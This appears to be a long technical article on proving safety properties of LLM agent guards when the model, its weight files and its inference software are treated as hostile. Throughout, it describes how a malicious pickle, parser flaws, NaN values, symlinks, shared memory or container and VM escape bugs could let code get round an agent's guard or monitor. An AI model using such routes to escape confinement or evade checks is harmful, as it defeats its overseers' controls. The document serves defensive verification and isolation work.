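Suppose another agent has a tool that deletes the n oldest files, and its guard permits the deletion if n ≤ 10. In the proof, n is a natural number, so the agent never deletes more than ten files at a time. If the parser returns −1, the guard permits the deletion, and a Python program that selects the files up to position −1 deletes every file except the last. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover negative numbers.

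Another unexpected value is NaN ("not a number"), which Python's JSON decoder accepts by default. Comparisons such as "greater than" are always false for NaN, so a guard that blocks payments when the amount is greater than 100 would allow a payment whose amount is NaN.

To rule out such values, the engineer can place the havoc on the bytes of the server's reply and verify a small decoder that meets this condition:

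for every sequence of bytes b, decode(b) either fails or returns a value of r's type within the stated ranges, and it changes nothing else.

For the example agent, the decoder should accept only a call to write_file with exactly two strings, and reject repeated fields and replies above a fixed size. The server has already converted the model's own notation into a common format, so the engineer needs one decoder instead of verified versions of all 21 parsers. If the server is isolated, a flaw in one of those parsers can affect only b.

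### Separating the parser from the weights

In August 2026, Boyd Kane's *LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines* proposed a design in which the machine holding the weights outputs only scores over tokens, and another machine samples tokens and parses the output. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the first machine would send about 300 kilobytes per token, rather than the few bytes needed for a token ID.

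PyTorch describes a less drastic separation in a serving gateway called SMG. The gateway, written in Rust, converts text to tokens and back outside the inference engine, so the engine can be used mainly for work that needs a graphics processor. This is meant to improve speed, but it also moves some text processing off the machine that holds the weights.

Either design could protect the weights from a faulty parser. The guard's property, however, depends on whether the parser can reach d, so moving an unverified parser from the server into the agent's process would put that property at greater risk. The flaw in the Qwen3 Coder parser, for example, would then let an expression run in the process that holds d instead of on an isolated server. An engineer who cannot verify the parser should keep it on the server or run it in a separate process with no access to the agent's memory or files.

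## Confining the inference process

An engineer can make the proof hold without showing that any of the inference software is safe. This requires assuming that the software may run any code and putting it behind a boundary that lets only a reply message through to the verified program. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing line of work on agents that treats the model as untrusted and uses isolation to enforce a system's invariants. To support the return-value assumption, the boundary must enclose the loader, tokenizer, kernels, server and output parsers as well as the model.

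### Why havoc covers a confined call

Suppose the agent runs in one process and all the inference software runs in another. The agent sends a request and later copies the reply into a buffer, c. Let s be the verified state, which includes the agent's variables and code, its settings, and every file that the property covers. The inference process has memory and temporary files of its own, which are not part of s. The argument needs two premises:

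- Confinement: whatever code the inference process runs, it can affect s only by choosing the bytes that arrive in c.
- Decoding: for every sequence of bytes b, decode(b) either fails or returns a value of r's type, and it changes nothing except r.

A model call then changes the state in two steps:

s → s[c := b] → s[c := b, r := decode(b)]

The first step follows from the confinement premise, and the second follows from the decoding premise. Nothing later in the program reads c, so the proof can omit it. That leaves s[r := v], where v is decode(b). "havoc r" allows every v, so it covers the call no matter how an attacker's code produced b. If decoding fails or no reply arrives, the agent does nothing and the guard's property still holds.

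Model loading needs no separate treatment because it also happens in the inference process. A malicious pickle can run code there and leave a thread behind, but the thread can only influence later replies. When a supervisor restarts a crashed inference server, the agent keeps running with d unchanged, so nobody has to establish the proof's starting state again.

The decoding premise is about a short program that the engineer can verify. Most of the work is in confinement, which depends on an operating system, a processor and a lot of configuration.

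### Proofs about unknown code

Researchers in formal verification call a program robustly safe if its safety property holds whatever untrusted code runs alongside it. *System M* (2015), a logic for programs that run code supplied by an adversary, credits the idea to Gordon and colleagues. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) has a proof rule very close to the confinement premise. The rule applies to any program whose side effects stay within a stated set of memory locations, Σ, and assumes almost nothing else about that program. For the agent, Σ would contain only c.

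Such a rule needs some mechanism that keeps the side effects within Σ. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, study a capability machine, a processor that requires an unforgeable token, called a capability, for every memory access. A capability consists of a permission, a start, an end and a current address. Suppose the reply buffer occupies addresses 4000 to 4999, d is at address 9000, and the only writable memory that the untrusted code can reach is the buffer, through the capability

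(read-write, 4000, 5000, 4000).

Before each access, the processor checks that start ≤ address < end. If the code moves the current address to 9000 and tries to write, the check fails and the machine stops. The code also can't create a wider capability, because every instruction that creates a capability derives it from one with more authority.

Rousseau and colleagues express this as a universal contract, which applies to any code, whereas an ordinary contract specifies what one piece of code does when the starting state meets some condition. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) attaches the contract to the processor's cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, so that it covers whatever instructions are in memory. Under the contract in *Cerisier*, unknown code cannot exceed the authority of its capabilities or break an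 invariant that the engineer has registered, such as "address 9000 holds d₀". The code may still crash or run forever, which the guard's property also allows. Rousseau and colleagues checked their definitions and proofs with the Rocq proof assistant.

These theorems are about mathematical models of particular processors. Most inference servers run Linux on commercial processors and graphics cards, and an engineer who deploys one has no universal contract to cite. The proofs show that the form of the argument is sound, but the engineer has to rely on trust and testing to judge whether a given Linux machine satisfies the confinement premise.

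### How the premises fail

The inference process needs its own user account, without administrator rights. If it shares the agent's account, it can edit the agent's files, and confinement fails.

Shared directories cause subtler problems. The server needs to read the weights, so the engineer can give it read-only access to their directory. Letting it also write to /srv/agent/out is risky, even though the property permits writes there, because hostile code could create a symbolic link in that directory, named x, that points to /etc. If the model then returns the path /srv/agent/out/x/passwd, the guard may accept it and the agent will overwrite a system file. The example proof assumed that no such link exists. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a real symbolic link flaw that could allow files on the host to be overwritten. The flaw was in the jailer, a program that adds a second layer of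 protection around Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines.

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains which problems count as flaws in gVisor, a sandbox for containers. If an operator deliberately configures a sandbox to have access to a host directory, then reading that directory is intended behavior, so no advisory will warn about it.

Some programs exchange messages through shared memory to save time. This undermines the decoding premise, which treats b as fixed. Suppose the decoder reads a length of 10 from the reply, finds it acceptable, and reads the length again when it copies the data. Between the two reads, the inference process can change the 10 to 10,000. The agent should therefore copy the whole reply into private memory, up to a fixed limit, and decode only the copy.

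When the agent starts the server itself, the server can inherit the agent's credentials. A new process normally receives its parent's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and may also receive the parent's open files. If a file is open for writing, the new process can write to it even when running under an account that could not have opened it. Having a separate service manager start the server is safer, with a short list of environment variables and none of the agent's open files.

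An inference process with network access may be able to bypass the guard. Suppose the agent writes files by calling a small web service on the same machine. If the inference process can connect to that service, it can request a write outside /srv/agent/out without going through the guard, which would have refused it. gVisor's list of examples includes a similar case, in which an attacker exposes the control socket of Docker, a container manager, inside a sandbox and then uses it to create containers with no sandbox. The developers do not count this as a flaw in gVisor, since secure deployments do not expose the socket. For the agent, the simplest rule is that the inference process may accept connections from the agent but not open any of its own.

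Such a rule must also still apply after a restart. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes blocked outgoing ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, only when it first created a network. When the Docker service restarted, Docker Sandboxes rebuilt the network without the block. A process could hardly use ICMP to operate a file service, but losing a rule for ordinary connections in the same way would have made the confinement premise false without any change to the configuration files.

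The reply decoder must handle hostile bytes, whatever the server normally sends. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F** (2023) addresses this problem for programs in F*, a language for writing verified software. It enforces assumptions about unverified code with run-time checks because proving them would take too much effort. The range and type checks in the agent's decoder likewise enforce assumptions about the model's reply.

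### From a separate process to a separate machine

Every boundary removes the inference software from the trusted computing base and adds whatever enforces the boundary. The table leaves out graphics cards, which change the comparison considerably.

| Boundary | What the engineer trusts instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same process | Nothing new, because all the inference software stays trusted | None |
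| Separate process with a system-call filter | The host's kernel, the filter and the program that applies it | Fitting a filter to each workload |
| Container | The host's kernel, the container software and its settings | Maintaining images and settings |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, its file helper and a smaller part of the host's kernel | Slower system calls |
| Small virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor, the host's virtualization code and the processor's support for it | Memory for a second operating system |
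| Separate machine | The agent's network software and the firewall rules | Another computer |
| Hosted service | The agent's network software, HTTP client and encryption library | Fees, and a provider that sees every prompt |

The trusted computing base includes all the parsers in the first row and the decoder in every other row. Sending the reply across a boundary probably adds little delay, because the reply is usually a few kilobytes of text that took the model seconds to produce. Loading many gigabytes of weights through a slower file interface may take noticeably longer.

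A system-call filter limits which requests a process can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. It works well for a program that only reads a channel, computes and writes a reply. Bubblewrap is one tool for building such sandboxes on Linux. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41163*, versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 had a flaw if an administrator had installed them to run with elevated rights. A user could attach to bubblewrap with a debugging facility while it set up the sandbox, then misuse its privileged operations.

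Containers give a group of processes a separate view of files, users and network connections, but they all use the host's kernel. In April 2026, Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes, described a Linux kernel flaw that let an unprivileged process use the kernel's cryptography interface to corrupt the copies of recently used files that Linux keeps in memory (Daytona, 2026). On machines with several customers, code in one sandbox could change file contents that another sandbox read. Daytona observed no escape to the host.

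The inference server could change s without escaping its container in the usual sense, and whether it escaped makes no difference to the proof. Suppose the agent and the server run in two containers built from the same base image. If the kernel keeps one cached copy of the guard's Python file for both containers, the server could alter the guard's code before the agent loads it.

gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry handles every system call itself and passes none straight through. The Sentry in turn may make only a restricted set of calls to the host, and it cannot open files or create sockets there unless the operator uses certain options. An attacker therefore usually has to break the Sentry first and then the Linux restrictions around it. The price is lower performance in some workloads, and every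 kernel feature that a program needs has to exist in the Sentry too.

gVisor's categories for flaws do not match what a proof needs. Its developers class the deletion of /etc/passwd on the host, by code inside a sandbox, as denial of service. Since the guard's property survives a crash or a hang, an engineer might skip every advisory with that label. But deleting a file outside /srv/agent/out changes the verified state.

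A virtual machine has its own operating system, and the processor helps isolate it from the host. On Linux, the kernel handles this through KVM, which Firecracker also uses. In July 2026, researchers disclosed a KVM flaw called Januscape, CVE-2026-53359. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, explains that someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could crash the host and perhaps take it over, if the host allowed nested virtualization (running virtual machines inside other virtual machines). Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The fix adds one more comparison before KVM reuses a page of its memory tables, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. An operator who can't install the fix can turn off nested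 virtualization, which an inference server doesn't need.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error in Firecracker that might let an administrator inside the virtual machine run code on the host if other conditions are met, such as the use of a custom kernel. The error affects only operators who turned on an optional way of connecting devices, which AWS says may be faster than the default. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it.

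Several of these failures, including the jailer and bubblewrap flaws, were in the code that sets up a boundary. Another flaw of this kind was in runsc, the program that starts gVisor's sandboxes. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail*, runsc began with nearly full administrator rights, which let ordinary users reach restricted files. Setup code is easy to forget in a list of trusted components because it finishes before the model loads. Hostile code should not be allowed to influence the setup code's inputs or start it again.

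If the inference software runs on a separate machine, it shares no kernel, memory or disk with the agent. The engineer still has to trust the firewall and the code that receives network traffic on the agent's machine. Stolen passwords remain a danger, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the inference machine should hold no password, key or administrative account that works on the agent's machine.

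### Graphics processors

A graphics card weakens most of the boundaries in the table because programs use it through a driver, part of which runs in the kernel. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (2025) calls these kernel drivers untrustworthy because their size and complexity make them prone to flaws. It proposes moving them out of the kernel, into either ordinary processes or compartments enforced by hardware capabilities, but commercial drivers still run in the kernel.

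Programs control the driver mainly through ioctl, a system call whose meaning depends on the device. A system call filter must therefore allow ioctl, which exposes a large part of the driver. gVisor's introduction to security warns that it may be impossible to write a secure filter for programs that depend on such broad calls. If a process or container uses the card, the driver therefore stays in the trusted computing base.

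The card can also read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The processor's usual separation between processes does not apply to DMA. If hostile code could give the card an arbitrary memory address, the card could overwrite d while the agent waited for a reply. A component called an IOMMU prevents this by checking each address a device uses against a table of permitted memory. In a discussion among gVisor Users (2023), someone asked whether gVisor stops a program from starting arbitrary transfers on machines without an IOMMU. Jamie Liu replied that gVisor adds no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's kernel driver configures.

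Containers need extra software to use NVIDIA GPUs, and attackers have escaped containers through that software more than once. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes the GPU available to a container as it starts.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A container could escape to the host, and the first patch was incomplete | 1.17.4, which also fixes the bypass, CVE-2025-23359 |
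| CVE-2025-23266 | A setup program on the host accepted unsafe environment variables | An update from July 2025 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | The toolkit checked something and used it later, leaving time to change it | 1.19.1 |

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the first flaw and withheld the details until NVIDIA finished the patch. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the second, which has a CVSS score of 9.0 and gave a malicious container full administrator rights on the host. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) traces it to a hook, a helper program that runs on the host during setup. The toolkit started the hook without first restricting the environment variables. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* covers the third.

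Exploiting the hook flaw required a malicious container. Someone who downloads a complete image from the model's publisher is fully exposed, while an engineer who builds the image from known parts and adds a stranger's weights only after the container has started is probably less exposed. Sandboxes made for agents have had escape flaws too. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists one in NVIDIA's OpenShell with a severity score of 9.9.

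A better arrangement is to detach the card from the host and assign it to a single virtual machine. The driver then runs inside that machine, and an attacker who takes over the driver gains little outside it. The host's security depends on the IOMMU and the code that configures it, which on Linux is the VFIO framework. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes this arrangement as direct access to a device in an "IOMMU protected environment". Red Hat's *Managing GPU devices in virtual machines* requires operators to enable the IOMMU before they assign a card. It also describes dividing one card among several virtual machines, but the software that divides the card stays on the host and must be trusted as well.

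The choice of virtual machine matters because support for GPU passthrough varies. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes how to run a container inside a small virtual machine with its own GPU. Firecracker's developers were still working on passthrough in 2026. ShadowCurse (2026) proposed code in April for passing physical devices to a Firecracker virtual machine, and the proposal was still open in June.

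Running inference on a separate machine puts the graphics card, its driver and its memory access on the other side of the network, so the agent's machine needs no graphics card. This removes more from the trusted computing base than any setting on a shared host can, and for most deployments it is the easiest boundary to justify in a proof.

### What seL4's proofs establish

The boundaries so far rest on kernels that nobody has proved correct. seL4 is a small kernel with machine-checked proofs, about 10,000 lines of code in its verified 64-bit RISC-V version. According to the project, seL4 has proofs of these properties, though not on every processor:

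- The C code does exactly what the specification describes.
- The compiled program does what the C code describes.
- A program running on the kernel cannot modify data without authorization, which the project calls integrity.

The integrity property is almost the same as the confinement premise. If the engineer gives the inference process no write access to the agent's memory, the theorem implies that no code in that process can change d. In more than 15 years, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, though the developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the startup code.

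seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the theorem's assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM, about 1,200 lines of startup code and the hardware. The most important assumption for inference is that no device misuses DMA. The kernel cannot ensure this by itself. According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, without an IOMMU one has to trust the hardware and drivers of every device that can use DMA. seL4 can use an IOMMU on some machines, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions takes one into account.

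This rules out the obvious design, in which seL4 runs the agent in one compartment and a Linux system with a graphics card in another. The Linux system might run hostile code, so nobody can trust its driver to use DMA safely. The gap is wider on x86 servers because the verified version for 64-bit x86 has no support for virtual machines and no integrity proof. According to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*, verification for several processor cores is still in progress. Inference servers normally have dozens of cores.

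An unverified version of seL4 may be able to drive a current accelerator, but this work is at an early stage. On the seL4 mailing list (2024), one contributor suggested a small driver that would only divide a card into virtual devices and hand these to Linux systems. Potanin (2026) got Linux running under seL4 on a recent NVIDIA board. The walkthrough, *seL4, Microkit, and Alpine Linux on the Jetson AGX Orin Devkit*, covers the network but not the graphics processor.

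seL4 fits better on the agent's side, on a machine without an accelerator. The engineer would still have to supply a file system and a network driver, and network cards usually use DMA too. Drivers of this sort are within reach of proof. Stewart and Malecha (2025), in *Verified ZynqMP DMA Driver in Concurrent Separation Logic*, presented one for the DMA controller of a small embedded chip. Their driver belongs to a system built on another small kernel, NOVA. *Towards modular specification and verification of concurrent hypervisor based isolation* conjectures that proofs about every program on a NOVA machine would add up to robust safety for the whole machine, provided that someone also proves the devices correct.

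### Hosted models

When a company runs the model as a service, its servers take the place of the inference process. The agent's engineer can't inspect those servers, but doesn't need to for the guard's property to hold, because even a provider that an attacker has completely taken over can only choose b.

An HTTP client, an encryption library and the decoder remain on the agent's side. The first two are large programs that read bytes from outside, and such software can have many flaws. According to daniel.haxx.se (2026), the blog of the lead developer of curl, a widely used client library written in C, the project had confirmed 81 flaws by that point in 2026. The blog's *25 years on Apple computers* (2026) lists nine security fixes in a single release that September. Python agents often use other clients, but few projects document their flaws as thoroughly as curl does.

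Many of these flaws do not threaten the proof. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes one from 2001, CVE-2026-8932, in which an application could reuse an existing connection when it should have authenticated again. An earlier curl release fixed a skipped check on a server's certificate, which daniel.haxx.se lists as CVE-2025-13034. At worst, such errors let an impostor answer in the provider's place, and havoc already covers that answer. The proof still holds if the encryption library misidentifies the provider, as long as the library doesn't corrupt memory.

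curl's lead developer estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 flaws (17 percent). Those 14 are the first to check for violations of the frame condition, although a logic error can also break it, for example by saving a download in the wrong place.

The engineer can use confinement again to move both libraries out of the agent's process. A small relay program, running under its own account, makes the encrypted connection and passes the provider's reply to the agent through a pipe. An attacker who exploits the HTTP client then controls only the relay, but can use it to send the agent any bytes. The agent has to trust its own kernel, the relay's confinement and the decoder.

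Some hosted services can also call tools themselves if the customer supplies the tools' passwords or keys. This lets the provider use those tools without going through the guard. The agent should keep such keys and make the calls itself, after the check.

None of these boundaries keeps the agent's data secret. The inference process reads every prompt, and so does a hosted provider. Even a process with no network access can put a secret from one request into its reply to another, and the agent may then write that secret to a file that others can read. Hardware can also leak information. gVisor offers little protection against such leaks, and seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing differences.

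Confinement also does not make the answer correct. A different agent might need to know that a particular program produced a result, for example because it pays out the amount that the program calculates. Rousseau and colleagues prove a property of this kind for a client that receives a result through an untrusted intermediary. The processor attests to the identity of the program that computed the result, and the client checks that identity before using the result. The guard on file paths is safe for every answer, so it does not need this check.

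## Writing and checking the trust statement

A trust statement lists the components and conditions that a proof's claim about the deployed system depends on. Papers that prove properties of agents usually include one, often under a heading such as "threat model" or "trusted base". Several of these papers treat the model as hostile but do not mention the software that runs it, so an engineer who copied their lists could leave out the pickle loader.

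### The proof in *Containment Verification*

Moon and Varshney used a proof to verify the dispatch loop of PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework that represents an agent as a graph. Each node emits an action, and the loop follows the edge with the matching label to the next node.

In the Dafny source, a method with no body stands for the model call and can return any value of type Action. The loop emits an event whenever it acts, and a policy restricts these events. The policy lets the agent read files only under its workspace directory, call only tools on an allowlist, and take steps only up to a fixed limit. If the loop refuses an action, it emits an event with no effect.

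The proof relates an abstract model, which describes the permitted behavior, to a concrete model of the dispatch loop. In both, a step takes the program from state s to state s′ after action a and emits event e. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step. Dafny checks two claims:

1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies the policy, whatever actions the language model returns.
2. Every step of the concrete model matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding event. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, so does the concrete one.

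The two models start in matching states, so by induction every step of every concrete run satisfies the policy. Dafny then compiles the verified implementation to Python.

The theorem is about events in a mathematical model. Moon and Varshney extend it to the deployed program on the condition that every externally visible effect of the program corresponds to an event in the concrete model. They call this condition effect-faithfulness.

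Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs in an automated process, which they ran four times on two agents. One agent reads files, and the other retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. In tests, the compiled Python program recorded only permitted events, even when given forbidden actions.

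One specification for the document agent required every tool call to be on the allowlist, but the model of the program never recorded tool calls, so this condition was always true. The agent's sensitive operation was reading documents, which the condition did not cover. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks, and Moon and Varshney propose a further check to catch such cases.

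The file property also needs careful wording. In the published excerpt, every recorded path must start with the workspace directory. If "starts with" compares only characters, a path such as /workspace/../etc/passwd would pass, even though it leads outside the workspace. The example agent's guard prevents this by normalizing paths.

Moon and Varshney list what a user of the deployed system still has to trust:

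- the policy, and the relations that match abstract states and events to concrete ones
- the condition that the agent has no external effects except through the verified loop
- the output parser, the function that supplies actions, and a small shim that passes them to the loop
- the Dafny verifier and compiler

The function that supplies actions calls the inference software. An engineer can use any Python function that returns values of type Action. The proof is the same whether that function sends a request to a hosted service or loads a pickle and runs the model in the agent's process.

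### How a pickle breaks effect-faithfulness

Suppose a PocketFlow agent loads its model from a malicious pickle when it first needs an action:

1. The function that supplies actions calls the pickle loader. Code in the file reads a private document outside the workspace and sends it to another computer.
2. The verified loop has not yet received an action, so it emits no event for this.
3. The model returns a permitted action, and the loop emits a permitted event.

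Every recorded event satisfies the policy, but the first step had an external effect that matches none of them. Effect-faithfulness is therefore false, and the guarantee no longer applies to the running program. Moon and Varshney's tests would not reveal the problem if they checked only the recorded events.

A pickle could instead change the workspace directory to "/", just as the weight file in the earlier example changed d. The Dafny model treats this directory as a constant. After the change, the agent might read /etc/passwd through the verified loop and emit an event for it. Every effect would still pass through the modelled interface, but the program would no longer behave like the concrete model. A trust statement therefore needs both effect-faithfulness and the frame condition that nothing outside the verified code may change that code or its state.

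Moon and Varshney state that the theorem does not cover direct Python calls, access to files outside the interface, or bugs in the Python runtime. They recommend a sandbox for these and a review of the code that supplies actions. A pickle loader falls into this group, so their exclusions implicitly include the inference software. They also say that nobody has to trust the AI model, but a hurried reader could take this to include the model's files.

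### Trust assumptions in other agent proofs

In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) aims to prove that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or opening network connections. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The paper treats the language model as an adversary that can affect the world only through tool calls, and assumes that the runtime can intercept every call before it takes effect. This is another form of the return-value assumption. Metere also assumes that the runtime is correct, and puts the weights, training data and sampling out of scope. The out-of-scope list does not include the inference software, although one could count it as part of the runtime.

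The paper treats the verification tools more carefully. Each skill comes with a record of the tools that checked it and their versions. One of Metere's theorems requires a script analysis that never misses an effect, but the default implementation searches the scripts for text patterns. That search may miss a dangerous call under an unfamiliar name, so a trust statement should name the analysis tool that actually ran.

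Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted text. A monitor allows or refuses each tool call. Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text, and calls the agent secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. The main theorem covers monitors that, when the agent first reads untrusted text, permanently withdraw every tool an injected instruction could call. The proofs and examples take up about 31,600 lines in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant.

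Dongol lists seven assumptions about the deployed system. None names the inference software, but faulty or hostile inference software could violate any of them:

| Assumption | What it requires | How inference software could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan | Code in the interpreter's process changes the plan |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | A weight file's code opens a network connection |
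| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The server downloads an image from a link |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | Code in the server reports the refusal to an outsider |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Code in the agent's process sends out this information |
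| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | The server keeps text from an earlier session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs | Code in the agent's process edits the user's calendar |

Isolating the server would not protect all seven. A hostile server with no network access could still store text from one session and use it in the next. The main theorem also assumes that the model follows injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. A server under an attacker's control could instead wait for a particular secret to appear, a case that Dongol leaves to future work. The example agent's guard still works with such a server, but a proof about leaks may not hold. Dongol's paper covers leaks through prompt injection but does not cover malicious model files.

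*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the danger. Its system translates each proposed action into logical constraints, which a solver checks before the action runs. The paper treats the model as an adversary that knows the rules and tries to break them, but cannot tamper with the trusted components' memory. Code in a pickle file would violate this assumption if the loader shared a process with the solver. The threat model does not mention loaders or servers, so an engineer would have to work out what protects that memory.

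*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records and restricts agents' actions. The paper sets out its assumptions in a way worth copying. It numbers them, lists the components inside and outside the trusted base, and excludes attackers who have administrator rights on the host. But code from a model file could run under the same account as PunkGo, and could then probably edit PunkGo's records directly without administrator rights. Such code fits neither the attacker that the paper excludes nor the untrusted agent that has to go through PunkGo.

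### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They read the code and tested it with unusual inputs, network faults and crashes. All 16 bugs they found were outside the verified protocols:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Code between the verified program and its environment | Protocol |
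|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The researchers found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of looking, which is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. But the study excluded bugs in operating systems and hardware, so it does not show that those components are safer than the interface code.

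One of the Verdi bugs resembles the parser flaws in inference servers. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not escape them in a client's data, so a client could hide a second command in the argument of the first. In Chapar, a standard library function kept part of a message after failing to send it and could later join that part to another message. In both cases, the verified code was correct but relied on false assumptions about the surrounding code.

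Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The specification bug was easier to overlook. IronFleet's server discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had proved, but anyone relying on the proof would still need to know that it does not guarantee that the server discards duplicates.

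Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, show a similar pattern. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, found six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end that made the compiler produce wrong code. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, although the assembler caught the resulting errors. Csmith also found a handful of crashes. After about six processor-years of testing, it had found no errors in CompCert's optimization steps, although it had found bugs in those steps in every other compiler tested.

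CompCert's developers responded by verifying more of the front end. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, one of them said that Csmith later found missing cases in versions 2.0 and 2.1, which added 64-bit integers. The missing cases made the compiler stop with an internal error. An engineer would notice that failure, but wrong code from the compiler could invalidate a proof without anyone noticing.

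Other teams verify a design and then write the program separately. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, which sells testing software, describes bugs in programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Nobody had proved that these programs matched the specification, so the bugs are not failures of verified code.

A trust statement should say whether the theorem is about a design, a model of the program or the code that runs. *S-Bus* (2026) makes this clear. It describes a system that coordinates several agents, and gives proofs about an abstract algorithm and about data types with the same structure as those in the Rust program. A proof that the whole Rust program matches the algorithm is future work.

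### A trust statement for two deployments

The statement should begin with the property in plain words. For the example agent, it could be:

Nothing in the model's files, software or answers can change a file on the agent's machine outside /srv/agent/out, except files that belong only to the inference software.

The exception matters because a virtual machine's disk is usually a file on its host. The statement should then give the exact version of the agent's code and the point where the proof places the havoc. Next, it should have one row for each component, with its treatment, the evidence and an observation that would show the assumption to be false.

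In the first deployment, the agent loads a pickle into its own process with the ordinary loader.

| Component | Treatment | Evidence | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and guard | Verified | Machine-checked proof with the havoc on r | Running code that differs from the verified code |
| The model's answer, r | Abstracted as a value | The proof covers every value of r's type | A value outside that type |
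| This particular weight file | Trusted | A review of every import, call and alteration in the file | An operation that changes anything except m |
| Loader, and the functions the file calls | Trusted | A review of the installed versions | An effect that the reviewer missed |
| Model code, tokenizer and template engine | Trusted | Code review and tests with random text | An input that changes d, the guard or a file |
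| Numerical kernels and graphics driver | Trusted | Checks of array shapes, and security advisories | A write outside an array |
| Output parser | Trusted | A search for eval and similar functions, and random tests | Text that the parser runs as code |
| Verifier, compiler, Python, operating system and hardware | Trusted | Wide use and published tests | A false proof, or a flaw that changes the agent's state |

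Most of the evidence in this table is from reviews and tests, which cover only some inputs. A flaw in any component the table lists as trusted could make the property false. Adding a policy tool to the process would not help, because code in the pickle could change the tool too. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) notes that even the most capable products for controlling agents run in the same process as the agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, offers control within the application rather than isolation by the operating system.

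In the second deployment, a server loads safetensors weights inside a virtual machine that has its own graphics card. The agent runs outside the virtual machine.

| Component | Treatment | Evidence | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop, guard and reply decoder | Verified | Machine-checked proof with the havoc on the reply's bytes | Running code that differs from the verified code |
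| The server's reply | Abstracted as a value | The proof covers every sequence of bytes | A reply that changes after the agent has copied it |
| Model files, loader, kernels, server and output parser | Confined | The virtual machine's settings, and tests from inside it | An effect on the agent other than through the reply |
| Graphics card | Confined | Settings that assign it to this virtual machine, with the IOMMU on | A write by the card to the agent's memory |
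| Virtual machine monitor, KVM and setup code | Trusted | Versions that include the known fixes, with nested virtualization off | An escape such as Januscape |
| Firewall and shared directories | Trusted | Lists of open ports and shared directories, made after a restart | A writable shared directory, or a connection that bypasses the guard |
| Network software on the agent's side | Trusted | Security advisories and random tests | A reply that corrupts the agent's memory |
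| Verifier, compiler, Python, host operating system and hardware | Trusted | Wide use and published tests | A false proof, or a flaw that changes the agent's state |

The second statement holds for any model files, even a malicious pickle, as long as the agent itself doesn't open them. Safetensors still helps, because it makes it harder for an attacker to get the administrator rights that a flaw like Januscape requires.

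The engineer can use the last column to design tests. For the confinement row, they can run a program with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine and have it try to write to each shared directory and connect to each port on the host. Every attempt should fail. The test covers only the routes the program tries, but it would detect that a firewall rule had disappeared after a restart.

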